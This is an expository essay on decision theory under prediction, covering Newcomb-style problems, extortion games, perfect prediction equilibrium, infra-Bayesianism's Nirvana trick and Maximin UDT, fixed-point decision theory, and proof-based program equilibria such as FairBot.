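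Nozick describes the being's record of successful predictions and its rule for filling a box, but not what it wants. We could suppose that it wants to reward one-boxers, but that would only restate the rule. The article seems right about the original problem, but this doesn't show that it is right about extortionists or drivers in the desert, who plainly have interests.

One can also argue from the other direction that a participant in an ordinary game can do the predictor's job. Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* describes the prisoner's dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In the dilemma, two separated prisoners can each betray the other or keep silent. With one common set of payoffs, each gets 2 if both keep silent and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the two reason alike, each one's choice is good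 evidence of the other's, much as a choice of boxes is good evidence of what the predictor did.

Lewis's prisoners have clear preferences, but these do not explain why their choices match. Each prisoner gains 1 by betraying, whatever the other does, so a prisoner who gave his best response to a correct prediction would always betray, even if he predicted that his partner would keep silent. If a prisoner instead matches his partner's choice, a modeller can treat him as a utility maximiser only by adding a preference for matching that isn't in his payoffs. So even when a predictor has interests, the utility function that reproduces its behaviour may have little to do with them.

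### When both sides predict each other

In all these cases except Lewis's, one side predicts and the other has a policy. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Ghislain Fourny, Stéphane Reiche and Jean-Pierre Dupuy consider games in which every player predicts the others perfectly and everyone knows the outcome in advance. In standard game theory, a player evaluates a move by holding the other players' strategies fixed. In their theory, she assumes instead that if she had chosen differently, the others would have foreseen it and might have acted differently beforehand.

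The paper illustrates the method with a game of trust. Peter can end the game, which gives both players 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives both 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. The usual way to solve the game is backward induction, which starts from the last move. Mary would cheat, so Peter ends the game and both get 0.

Perfect prediction leads to a different outcome. Suppose everyone knows in advance that Peter will trust Mary and she will cheat. Peter would then end the game, since he prefers 0 to −1, and the foreseen outcome would not happen. Nobody can correctly foresee that outcome, so the players rule it out. Peter now gets 0 if he ends the game and 1 if he trusts Mary, so he trusts her. Mary cooperates because she reasons that if she were going to cheat, Peter would have known and ended the game first.

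The general procedure repeats these two steps, working forward from the start of the game. The players rule out an outcome if foreseeing it would lead someone to make a different move that guarantees him more. A player makes a move if every remaining outcome that could follow it is better for him than every remaining outcome that could follow his other moves. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy prove that exactly one outcome survives in any finite game where players take turns, see all earlier moves, face no chance events and are never indifferent between two outcomes. No other outcome of the game is better for both players.

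In such games the predictor has no choice of prediction, because only one would still come true if everyone knew it. The proof requires that no player is indifferent between two outcomes. Suppose that outcomes remained after two different moves by the same player, and that one of them was the outcome he liked least. He would strictly prefer every outcome remaining after the other move, so he would switch moves if he foresaw the worst one, and it should therefore have been eliminated already. If he could be indifferent, he might have no reason to switch, and the proof would fail.

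The result often agrees with backward induction. For games in which Peter either stops or hands Mary a choice between two outcomes, there are 18 possible combinations of strict preferences. The two methods agree in 15 of them. The game of trust is one of the three exceptions, and in the other two, perfect prediction leaves Mary worse off than backward induction would.

The ransomware example has the same form, with the extortionist as Peter and the company as Mary. Suppose that *c* is above zero. If the extortionist foresaw that he would attack and the company would refuse, he would stay away, since he prefers nothing to a loss. We can therefore eliminate that outcome. He can now expect $0 from staying away and $100 from attacking, so he attacks and the company pays. Backward induction gives the same answer, because a company that has already been attacked would rather lose $100 than $10,000.

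With exactly the same payoffs, Armstrong's company keeps its $100 because it has a policy for an attack that never comes, and the extortionist reads this policy before he decides whether to attack. Perfect Prediction Equilibrium assigns no plans to points that the game doesn't reach, so it can include a refusal that follows an attack but not one that prevents the attack. Even when both sides' preferences are fully known, the result therefore depends on whether the company can settle its policy first.

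If *c* is exactly zero, the elimination never starts, so all three outcomes remain. The extortionist no longer prefers staying away to attacking a refuser, so foreseeing a refusal gives him no reason to change his move. It is also not true that every outcome of attacking is better for him than staying away. The paper excludes ties from its general theory and mentions that the method can still work in some games that have them, but it doesn't work in this one.

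Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends the theory to games where players choose without any order of moves, again assuming no ties. He remarks that in practice one can remove ties by adding a little noise to the payoffs. For the extortionist, noise in either direction makes Perfect Prediction Equilibrium select attack and payment. Under Armstrong's approach the direction matters, so removing the tie this way amounts to choosing a selection rule. Noise that makes attacking a refuser slightly unpleasant leaves the refusing company with its data, and noise that makes it slightly pleasant costs the company $10,000.

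Fourny's version of the theory allows at most one equilibrium, and the ransomware game seems to have none. His method repeatedly eliminates any combination of choices that gives a player less than he could guarantee himself. Suppose again that *c* is above zero, and that a little noise breaks the tie between the two combinations without an attack. The extortionist can guarantee himself about $0 by staying away, and the company can limit its loss to $100 by paying. An attack followed by a refusal is worse than that for both, so it is eliminated. Attacking then guarantees the extortionist $100, and refusing guarantees the company about $0. Both combinations without an attack give him less than his new guarantee, and an attack followed by payment gives the company less than its own. These three are therefore eliminated too, which leaves no outcome for the players to predict.

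## The view that one should plan for the worst correct prediction

A company that doesn't know what an attack costs an extortionist can't tell how he treats companies that refuse to pay, but it can still work out the least that each policy could leave it with. A cautious agent ranks policies by this worst case, so it doesn't need to know the predictor's preferences. The most developed theory of this kind is infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts online as Diffractor. Kosoy explained its main ideas on Daniel Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021).

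Kosoy and Appel were addressing a broader problem than Newcomb's. A Bayesian agent spreads her belief over a range of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything that might happen, and shifts belief towards those that forecast well. Her forecasts are guaranteed to converge on the truth only if one of the hypotheses is true. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb points out that no agent can initially treat every environment as possible, so this condition is hard to meet. It is harder still when the environment contains a predictor, because an agent with a complete model of something that models her would need a complete model of herself, and she could then look up her own predicted act and do the opposite. Kosoy therefore treats Newcomb's problem as a special case of living in a world too complicated to describe.

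### Sets of probabilities and an imaginary adversary

Infra-Bayesianism replaces a Bayesian's single probability distribution with a set of distributions. For one yes-or-no event, a hypothesis might be that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.45. For an endless sequence of zeros and ones, it might be that every even-numbered digit is zero. The set then contains every distribution in which that holds, which leaves the odd-numbered digits completely open. A Bayesian has to assign definite odds to each odd-numbered digit, for example by averaging over the set, and these odds may be badly wrong if something cleverer than she is chooses the digits.

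A set of distributions gives a policy a range of expected utilities, and the agent goes by the lowest. Her rule is

*π*\* = argmax<sub>*π*</sub> min<sub>*e*∈*E*</sub> E<sub>*π*,*e*</sub>[*U*],

where *π* is a policy, *E* is the set of environments she considers and *U* is her utility. Kosoy and Appel picture an adversary called Murphy, after Murphy's law, who sees her policy and picks the environment that is worst for her. *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* describes him as a "malevolent deity".

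The agent usually has several such hypotheses and gives each a weight. She values a policy by taking its lowest value under each hypothesis and computing the weighted average. Murphy can therefore choose the worst case within each hypothesis, but not which hypothesis is true.

### The Nirvana trick

Murphy is too strong for Newcomb's problem if his predictions can be wrong, because the cautious rule then recommends two-boxing. Suppose that box B is opaque and that Murphy makes the prediction. If the agent takes one box, he can predict two-boxing and leave B empty, so she gets nothing. If she takes both, the worst he can do is leave her with $1,000.

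The obvious remedy is to add that the predictor foresees the agent's choice. Kosoy told Filan that this isn't a legitimate hypothesis in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Hypotheses in that field describe what the agent observes after each act, and they can't refer to an act she has yet to choose. Kosoy's solution is the Nirvana trick. Murphy can predict anything, but the agent assumes that if her act ever proves him wrong, she enters a state of infinite utility. Murphy tries to minimize her utility, so he avoids any prediction that she would falsify.

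| Agent's choice | Murphy predicts one box | Murphy predicts both boxes | Worst case without the trick | Worst case with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0, or infinite with the trick | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000, or infinite with the trick | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the trick, one-boxing guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

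A reader of an early version objected that a mispredicted one-boxer gets nothing in Newcomb's problem, so an infinite reward changes the problem. Kosoy replied that an agent who believes in the infinite reward and plays repeatedly will learn to collect the most money available. An onlooker would have to call the agent's behaviour rational, whatever the agent believes about an event that never occurs. Kosoy and Appel later found a less arbitrary reading, in which a false prediction is a contradiction and leaves an empty set of possible outcomes. By the usual mathematical convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinite.

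The trick also works when a prediction matters in one situation and is tested in another. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives her $1,000,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100 = $499,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Murphy could try to deny a payer her million by predicting that she would refuse. But the coin lands heads half the time, and his prediction would then be wrong because she pays, so he has to predict that she will pay.

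Under Kosoy and Appel's update rule, she still prefers to pay after the coin has landed heads, even though the million is out of reach. Ordinary updating favors keeping the $100 because it discards the branch that didn't happen. Their rule keeps that branch's contribution as a constant *b* and scales the remaining branch by its probability *λ*. After heads, *λ* is ½, and *b* is $500,000 if Murphy has predicted payment. Paying is then worth $500,000 − ½ × $100 = $499,950, the same as before the toss. If she refuses, the worst case is that Murphy predicted refusal, so refusing is worth $0.

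### The Maximin UDT theorem

Paying the mugger is also what updateless decision theory, or UDT, recommends. On this theory, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before she observed anything. Kosoy and Appel proved a theorem, which they call Maximin UDT, that connects the two:

argmax<sub>*π*</sub> inf<sub>*e*∈*S*</sub> E<sub>*π*·*e*</sub>[*U*] = argmax<sub>*π*</sub> E<sub>Θ(*π*)</sub>[*U*].

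On the left, *S* is a set of environments that may respond to the agent's whole policy. Each environment gives the probabilities of her next observation, given her policy, the history and her latest action. The left side gives the policies that do best in the worst of these environments ("inf" is a minimum that also covers infinite sets). On the right, Θ is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis built from *S*. It assigns to each policy the set of results that the environments in *S* would produce, and the expectation is the lowest in that set. The theorem states that both sides give the same policies for any utility function.

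The view mainly requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. This holds for a predictor that fills a box only if the agent would one-box in the next 100 rounds, but not for one that fills it only if she would one-box in every round forever.

If the predictor's response to each policy is specified exactly, *S* has a single member and the rule reduces to UDT. Otherwise, the natural course is to put one environment into *S* for each selection rule that might apply. For the extortionist who loses nothing by attacking a company that refuses, *S* would contain one environment in which he attacks companies that refuse and one in which he leaves them alone. The cautious company then pays the $100, because refusing could cost it $10,000.

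The theorem takes *S* as given, so it doesn't help the company decide which selection rules to allow for. It also assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. The next problem is whether she could hold that hypothesis as a belief about her surroundings.

### Predictions that nobody can test

The hypothesis Θ lists the results of each policy directly. An agent who thinks of herself as acting in one of several environments has a weaker description of the problem. In each environment Murphy has already fixed a prediction, and only the infinite reward deters Murphy from choosing a wrong one. The two descriptions lead to the same choice for most problems, but not for the transparent boxes with a perfect predictor.

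Under the full-box rule, only the agent's response to a full box matters. Suppose Murphy predicts a complete policy, and the agent gets the infinite reward if she acts against that policy in the situation she actually meets. The four policies then give the following results, where ∞ is the infinite reward.

| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts "always one-box" | Murphy predicts "always two-box" | Murphy predicts "one-box if full, two-box if empty" | Murphy predicts "two-box if full, one-box if empty" | Guaranteed |
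|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Always two-box | ∞ | $1,000 | ∞ | ∞ | $1,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | $0 | $0 |

Suppose an agent one-boxes if B is full and two-boxes if it is empty. Murphy can predict that she would always take both boxes, and so leave B empty. She then takes both, as predicted. He was wrong about what she would do if B were full, but she never sees a full box. She is therefore guaranteed $1,000, the same as an agent who always two-boxes, so the cautious rule ranks the two policies equally. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* reaches the same result in a more general model, in which the agent learns to expect an empty box whatever her policy is.

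Always one-boxing does even worse. Under the simple rule, where the prediction is about the agent's actual act, it guaranteed $1,000,000, because she would immediately expose a false prediction. Naming the observation gave every policy a definite payoff, but it made the prediction about something that may never happen, and if it doesn't happen, Murphy can predict falsely without being refuted. So the agent is planning for the worst prediction she cannot refute, which may be false.

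The agent can guarantee far more with a predictor that occasionally errs than with one that never does. Suppose that whenever the predictor would leave B empty, there is a 1% chance that it fills the box anyway. If Murphy now makes the same false prediction, the agent sees a full box 1% of the time, takes it alone and proves him wrong. A 1% chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so Murphy has to predict her response to a full box correctly. Both policies that take one box on seeing it full now guarantee $1,000,000, while always two-boxing guarantees 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

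This depends heavily on the reward being infinite, since even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a slip would then have the same effect. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* instead uses bounded losses and treats a contradiction as zero loss, equivalent to receiving the top prize of $1,001,000. Murphy can then risk a false prediction. In a single round with a 1% error rate, this limits the conditional agent to an expected 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, the same amount that always two-boxing guarantees.

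When the game is repeated, the two policies' guarantees diverge. Over two rounds, the conditional agent's guarantee rises to an average of $20,900 a round, while the two-boxer's stays at $11,000. If Murphy keeps up the false prediction, his chance of escaping exposure is only 37% after 100 rounds and one in a thousand after about 690. In the long run, the conditional agent's guarantee approaches $1,000,000 a round. But this version gives someone who expects to meet the predictor only once no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

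### Pseudocausal and acausal problems

Kosoy and Appel call a problem pseudocausal if, whenever the predictor misjudges the agent, she has some chance of reaching a situation that would show the mistake. In an acausal problem, a false prediction can prevent her from ever reaching such a situation. The transparent-boxes problem is acausal if the predictor is perfect and pseudocausal if it occasionally fills box B by mistake. Newcomb's original problem and counterfactual mugging are pseudocausal even when the predictor is perfect.

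*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives an exact test. A problem is pseudocausal if it has a best policy *π*\* that meets this condition: if *π*\* would choose the same acts as another policy *π* in every situation that can arise for an agent following *π*, then *π* is also a best policy. The transparent-boxes problem fails this test. One best policy is to one-box if B is full and two-box if it is empty. An agent who always two-boxes finds B empty and takes both boxes, as the first policy would with an empty box, yet always two-boxing is far from best. The other best policy, always one-boxing, fails because an agent who one-boxes only if B is empty finds it empty and also takes one box, but that agent's policy is not best.

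A perfect predictor doesn't always cause this problem. If the predictor looks at the agent's response to an empty box instead, her best policy is to take only box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Murphy could leave her worse off only by showing her an empty box, but she would then take only that box, which would make the prediction wrong. The cautious rule therefore finds the right policy.

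The result depends on whether the agent accepts a loss in a bad situation to prevent that situation, or in a good situation to bring it about. A company that refuses to pay a ransom makes an attack worse for itself so that the attack won't happen. If an extortionist who attacks only when he expects payment wrongly expects the company to pay, he attacks, and the company's refusal shows that he was wrong. Parfit's hitchhiker, by contrast, gives up money in the city so that the driver will take him there. If she wrongly expects him not to pay, she leaves him in the desert, where he can't prove her wrong.

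Kosoy suggests that pseudocausality might serve as a condition of fairness, under which an environment may not punish an agent for what she would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. This is stricter than Yudkowsky and Soares's condition, which left it debatable whether an unseen choice counts as behaviour. Under the stricter condition, failing the transparent-box problem would not count against the theory. Failing the hitchhiker problem would not count against it either, even though being trusted to pay for a rescue is an obvious advantage to someone stranded in a desert. Kosoy told Filan that she wasn't sure whether the condition was good enough.

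Kosoy and Appel also found two ways to recover the UDT answer, both of which she called "a little hacky". One gives events that never happen an infinitely small probability, so that Murphy always runs some risk of exposure. The other has the agent occasionally act against her intention. Filan doubted that this would help, since an agent facing an empty box can't reach the full one by acting at random. Kosoy replied that the predictor guesses the agent's intention and then fills the box according to the act that will result, including any random flip. A predictor that wrongly expects the agent to intend two-boxing will then sometimes fill the box, which lets her expose the error. The method works only if the predictor responds to the random flips in this way.

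### Hoping for the best instead

The Nirvana trick combines pessimism with a reward for being mispredicted. In an online discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked whether an agent with the reverse combination, which assumes the best case and treats misprediction as infinitely bad, would behave the same way in Newcomb's problem. One reply said it would. Another warned that the penalty would make every policy look hopeless, but that is true only if the agent still assumes the worst case, and Shah had meant to change both the assumption and the payoff.

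A one-boxer's best case is $1,000,000 and a two-boxer's is $1,000, because for each of them the only other prediction carries the infinite penalty. Let *C*(*π*) be the set of predictions that an agent with policy *π* would not falsify, and let *V*(*π*, *g*) be her average payoff if the predictor makes prediction *g*. Kosoy and Appel's agent ranks policies by the minimum of *V*(*π*, *g*) over *C*(*π*), and Shah's ranks them by the maximum. In the opaque-box problem, *C*(*π*) has exactly one member when *π* is deterministic, so the minimum equals the maximum and the two rankings agree.

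When a policy has more than one correct prediction, planning for the worst and planning for the best can favor different policies. In the transparent variant where an accident empties B 1% of the time, an agent who one-boxes if B is full and two-boxes if it is empty has two correct predictions, with expected payoffs of $990,010 and $1,000. Always one-boxing has only one, with an expected payoff of $990,000. An agent who plans for the worst therefore always one-boxes, while an agent who plans for the best adopts the conditional policy because its best case is $10 higher. Murphy is another name for adversarial selection, where the worst correct prediction is chosen, and Shah's agent relies on benign selection, where the best one is.

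The two rules also score the reverse policy differently, which has no consistent prediction in that variant. The optimist scores it as infinitely bad and avoids it, while the pessimist scores it as infinitely good and would choose it for a reward it would never receive. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by requiring that, for every policy, Murphy has at least one option that avoids the infinite reward. The simple transparent rule doesn't meet this requirement, so the theory can't be applied until someone specifies what happens to the reverse agent.

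Untested predictions also mislead the optimist, but in the opposite cases. Under the full-box rule with a perfect predictor, her best case is $1,000,000 if she one-boxes on seeing B full and $1,000 if she always two-boxes, so she finds the policy that the pessimist misses. If the predictor instead considers her response to an empty box, an optimist who always two-boxes can assume that it will wrongly expect her to one-box on an empty box. It would then fill B, she would get $1,001,000, and nothing would reveal the error. In fact, a perfect predictor leaves B empty and she gets $1,000. The optimist therefore sees no need for the resolve that would deter a threat, while the pessimist undervalues concessions that would earn her a favour.

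### A working implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* implements the theory as a program for simple repeated choices. The program stores only the corner points of each set of distributions, because the lowest value always occurs at a corner. At each step, it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a grid, including policies that randomise. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value and updates on what it observes.

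Its version of Newcomb's problem has small stakes.

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The threshold accuracy of 0.55 comes from these payoffs. With a predictor of accuracy *α*, switching from always two-boxing to always one-boxing raises the chance that the opaque box is full by 2*α* − 1 and gives up the 1 in the other box. The average reward therefore changes by 10(2*α* − 1) − 1 = 20*α* − 11, which is positive when *α* is above 0.55. The program correctly one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5.

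This experiment contains no tie between correct predictions, because the forecast is a fixed function of the agent's policy. The program knows both this function and the payoffs, so Murphy has only one environment to choose from. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser with the same model of the predictor would have made the same choices. The program can handle an environment that responds to its policy, but the experiment gives no evidence about how it handles a predictor that can be right in more than one way.

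Pessimism does affect the other experiments, which use "bandits", a standard test in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown odds. In one, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism resets both probabilities before each pull. The program always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 a pull. Its regret, the shortfall from the best available choice, can reach 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 a pull, compared with 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first arm. The Bayesian agents in the comparison start out certain of one extreme case, so some pull the first arm. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian who spread her belief evenly over the allowed range would also have pulled the second arm.

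The last experiment shows both the benefit and the drawback of planning for the worst correct prediction. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the better arm sometimes loses 1,000. The program leaves open whether its world is risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, the program's median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent whose prior put only 1% on risky worlds had a median regret of 609.6 and a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the program. When 99% of worlds were safe, the program's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so in a typical run the program pulled it about 99 times to avoid a loss that could not occur there.

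### Is the worst case too bad?

The main argument for planning this way is that it gives a guarantee for every environment in the set. If the true environment has one of the properties in the agent's prior, and she can learn about these properties, then in the long run her expected utility is at least what that property guarantees, even if she doesn't understand the rest of the environment. Kosoy points out that best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee, since a policy's best case sets no lower bound on what the agent receives. Other cautious rules, such as minimising the largest possible regret, give different guarantees.

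One reader of the theory objected that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, and that he doesn't choose his policies by how well they do then. The reply is that an infra-Bayesian doesn't either, because she assumes the worst only about what her hypotheses leave open. She has a prior over many hypotheses, and one of them can limit the chance of a stroke to a low value. If some of them imply that an opponent's moves follow a pattern, she can bet on the pattern now and then, and stop if she keeps losing.

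How far this answers the objection depends on the stakes. Suppose the company gives weight *w* to the hypothesis that the extortionist never attacks refusers, and the rest to one that leaves his behaviour open. If the company assumes the worst in the open case, refusing is worth −$10,000 × (1 − *w*) and paying is worth −$100, so it refuses only if *w* is above 99%. A Bayesian who treated the open case as a coin toss would refuse if *w* were above 98%, so pessimism hardly changes the decision. But if the data were worth only $300, the cautious company would refuse only if *w* were above two-thirds, so it would pay at values between one-third and two-thirds, where the Bayesian would refuse.

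Learning could raise *w*, but the company can learn how the extortionist treats refusers only by refusing. The data is worth $10,000, so a refusal that goes badly costs $9,900 more than paying, as much as 99 successful refusals would save.

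## The view that the agent settles the matter through its own policy

An agent can sometimes choose a policy that leaves the predictor only one way to be right, as always one-boxing does under the simple transparent-box rule. A company that plans for the worst instead takes it as given that an extortionist may treat refusers in more than one way. Demski and Garrabrant answer the worry about steering by saying that the agent can choose her pattern of responses to her own advantage. On this view, the agent should first decide which options her policy will leave the predictor.

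### How an announced prediction steers behaviour

Steering is easiest to see when the predictor tells the agent what it expects. In an invented example, a forecaster who knows an investor well tells her each January whether she will sell or keep her shares that year. Keeping them gains $100 in nine years out of ten and loses $500 in the tenth, while selling gains nothing. The forecaster knows which kind of year is coming, but the investor doesn't.

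| Investor's response to the forecast | Forecasts that would come true | Her average yearly result |
|---|---|---|
| Do what he forecasts | Both | Anything from −$50 to $90 |
| Always keep | "Keep" | $40 |
| Always sell | "Sell" | $0 |
| Do the opposite | Neither | Undefined |

Suppose the investor does whatever the forecaster predicts, so his forecasts are always right. If he wishes her well, he forecasts a sale only before bad years, and she averages $90 a year. If he earns a commission on sales, he forecasts a sale every January, and she averages nothing. If he wants to hurt her, he forecasts a sale only before good years, and she loses an average of $50 a year.

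An agent doesn't solve the problem by doing the opposite of the prediction. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor facing such an agent either isn't accurate or doesn't share its prediction.

Always keeping the shares earns the investor $40 whatever the forecaster wants, but it makes no use of what he knows about the coming year. She earns $50 less than she would by following a helpful forecaster, a much larger share of the stakes than the $10 that always one-boxing costs in the accident variant. If she puts probability *q* on his being helpful and the rest on his being hostile, following him is better when 90*q* − 50(1 − *q*) > 40, or *q* is above about 0.64. So an investor with an honest friend in the business should probably follow him.

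### Choosing the policy in advance

Updateless decision theory compares whole policies, so it can consider which predictions each policy allows. Under the simple transparent-box rule, an agent who decides only after finding B empty takes both boxes, which is why the prediction of two-boxing can come true. An updateless agent decides beforehand that she would leave the $1,000 even if B were empty, so only the better prediction is consistent with her policy. If the predictor is accurate, she never finds B empty and never has to leave the $1,000 there. She prefers this policy to one of taking both boxes only when B is empty if she gives any probability to the predictor's choosing the worse prediction.

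In other cases she does have to pay. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She may show it to Bob, who then states the probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*<sup>2</sup> dollars, and Bob's own losses give him a reason to state what he believes. If Alice shows a low card, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob states 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice therefore hides a low card, accepting a 25-cent loss to reduce what she would have lost if the card had been high.

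Demski and Garrabrant note that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self who chooses the policy can foresee every situation, whereas a realistic agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along. A predictor might still have two correct predictions in a situation that the policy doesn't cover.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

Demski has also described fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), in which the agent selects the prediction itself. It is meant for cases where an agent's beliefs affect what happens. The agent starts with a function *b* instead of fixed probabilities. For any probabilities *p* she might adopt, *b*(*p*) gives what she thinks the probabilities would then be. Her final beliefs must satisfy *b*(*p*) = *p*, so that holding them doesn't make them false. Among the beliefs that pass this test, she adopts the ones with the highest expected utility.

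Heitzig's startup example illustrates this if the founder's own confidence, rather than an oracle's answer, drives the firm's chance of success, with the same fixed points at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Under FixDT, she should be 90% confident. The same reasoning applies to actions. If a robot's motor runs whenever the robot is confident that it will run, then "it will run" and "it will stay off" are both self-fulfilling, and the robot moves by believing the first.

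Demski doubts that an agent could learn which beliefs are self-fulfilling. Suppose the founder gives equal weight to the truth and to a false hypothesis, that the real chance of success always lies halfway between her belief and 0.1. If she believes 0.9, the true hypothesis gives a chance of 0.9 and the false one gives 0.5. The average is 0.7, so 0.9 is no longer a fixed point of her combined beliefs. The only one left is 0.1, so she believes that. However many firms she founds, about one in ten succeeds, and she learns nothing because both hypotheses predicted that rate.

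Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. If the founder's belief is slightly off an attractive fixed point, the true chance lies closer to that point than her belief does, so the evidence favours hypotheses that pushed her towards it. Near a repelling fixed point, such as 0.8, the true chance lies further from the point than her belief does, so the evidence moves her belief further away. Demski therefore considers limiting the choice to attractive fixed points, which an agent has some hope of learning. The founder could still choose 0.9 under this limit, but only if her belief had already come near it.

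He regards the limit as a real loss, because the attractive points may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful. In his example, a news network's forecasts of bank runs help to cause or prevent them. When more than one forecast would be accurate, the network publishes the one with the fewest runs. But this low-run outcome is a repelling point, and each week brings about 5% more runs than the network forecast. Its reporters honestly correct their forecasts upwards, and the number of runs keeps climbing.

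Choosing the best fixed point also assumes that the choice belongs to the agent. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* uses self-confidence as an example. People who believe they can improve tend to work at it and become competent, while people who doubt it may get steadily worse, so either belief can come true. The post advises choosing the most productive belief. One reader objected that a person is more like two agents in one body. One writes blog posts, and the other likes lying in bed and has at least partial control of the body. The first can sincerely predict that the person will get up early, but the second may still keep the person in bed.

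The difficulty is greater when someone else makes the prediction. An agent who one-boxes only if B is full may be certain that the predictor expects her to one-box, but her certainty doesn't cause B to be full. If she assumes that her own beliefs determine what the predictor expects, she is ranking policies by their best-case value, as Shah's optimist does. That is sound only if something ensures that the predictor selects, from the predictions that would prove correct, the one that is best for her.

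### Two programs that copy each other

In a program game, two players each submit a program, which reads the other program's source code and then plays on its player's behalf. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Most of the research uses the prisoner's dilemma. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

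The simplest program that sustains cooperation, often called CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither author gains by switching to another program. But one stray space in either copy makes both defect, so researchers looked for programs that respond to what an opponent does instead of how its code is written.

An obvious candidate is a program that predicts its opponent's act and does the same. When two such programs meet, they can both cooperate, which gives each author 3, or both defect, which gives each author 1. Both predictions are correct in either case, and the instruction to copy favours neither outcome. If the programs may randomise, cooperating with probabilities *x* and *y*, copying requires only that *x* = *y*, so any shared value from 0 to 1 is consistent. If each program makes its prediction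 by running the other, neither ever finishes.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used proofs instead of simulations. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic (a standard formal theory of the whole numbers) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. They remark that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent when FairBot plays against itself, but they prove that it cooperates.

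The proof relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. The notation □*P* means "*P* is provable". By Löb's theorem, if a formal system proves □*P* → *P*, it also proves *P*. This may be surprising, because □*P* → *P* means only that *P* is true if the system proves it, yet the system can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway.

Now let *A* be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument has four steps:

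1. The programs' code guarantees that □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*, because each cooperates if it can prove that the other does.
2. Anyone who can prove "*A* and *B*" can prove each part, so □(*A* and *B*) implies both □*A* and □*B*.
3. Together, these give □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
4. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" is provable. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for searches limited to proofs up to a fixed length, and it implies that two FairBots cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that how high the limit must be is still an open problem.

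FairBot reaches the good outcome because it needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Caspar Oesterheld explained in episode 49 of AXRP (Filan, 2026) that the logic doesn't depend on which act is the good one. If we swapped the labels "cooperate" and "defect", the same argument would guarantee mutual defection.

A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect does worse than FairBot, though it sounds more generous. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that swapping cooperation and defection throughout a pair of programs also swaps what they play. Two copies of the generous program therefore both defect, given enough time to search. Duclaux and colleagues also solved an open problem by showing that when the generous program meets a FairBot with the same search limit, the generous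 program cooperates and FairBot defects. The generous program therefore scores 1 against a copy of itself and 0 against FairBot.

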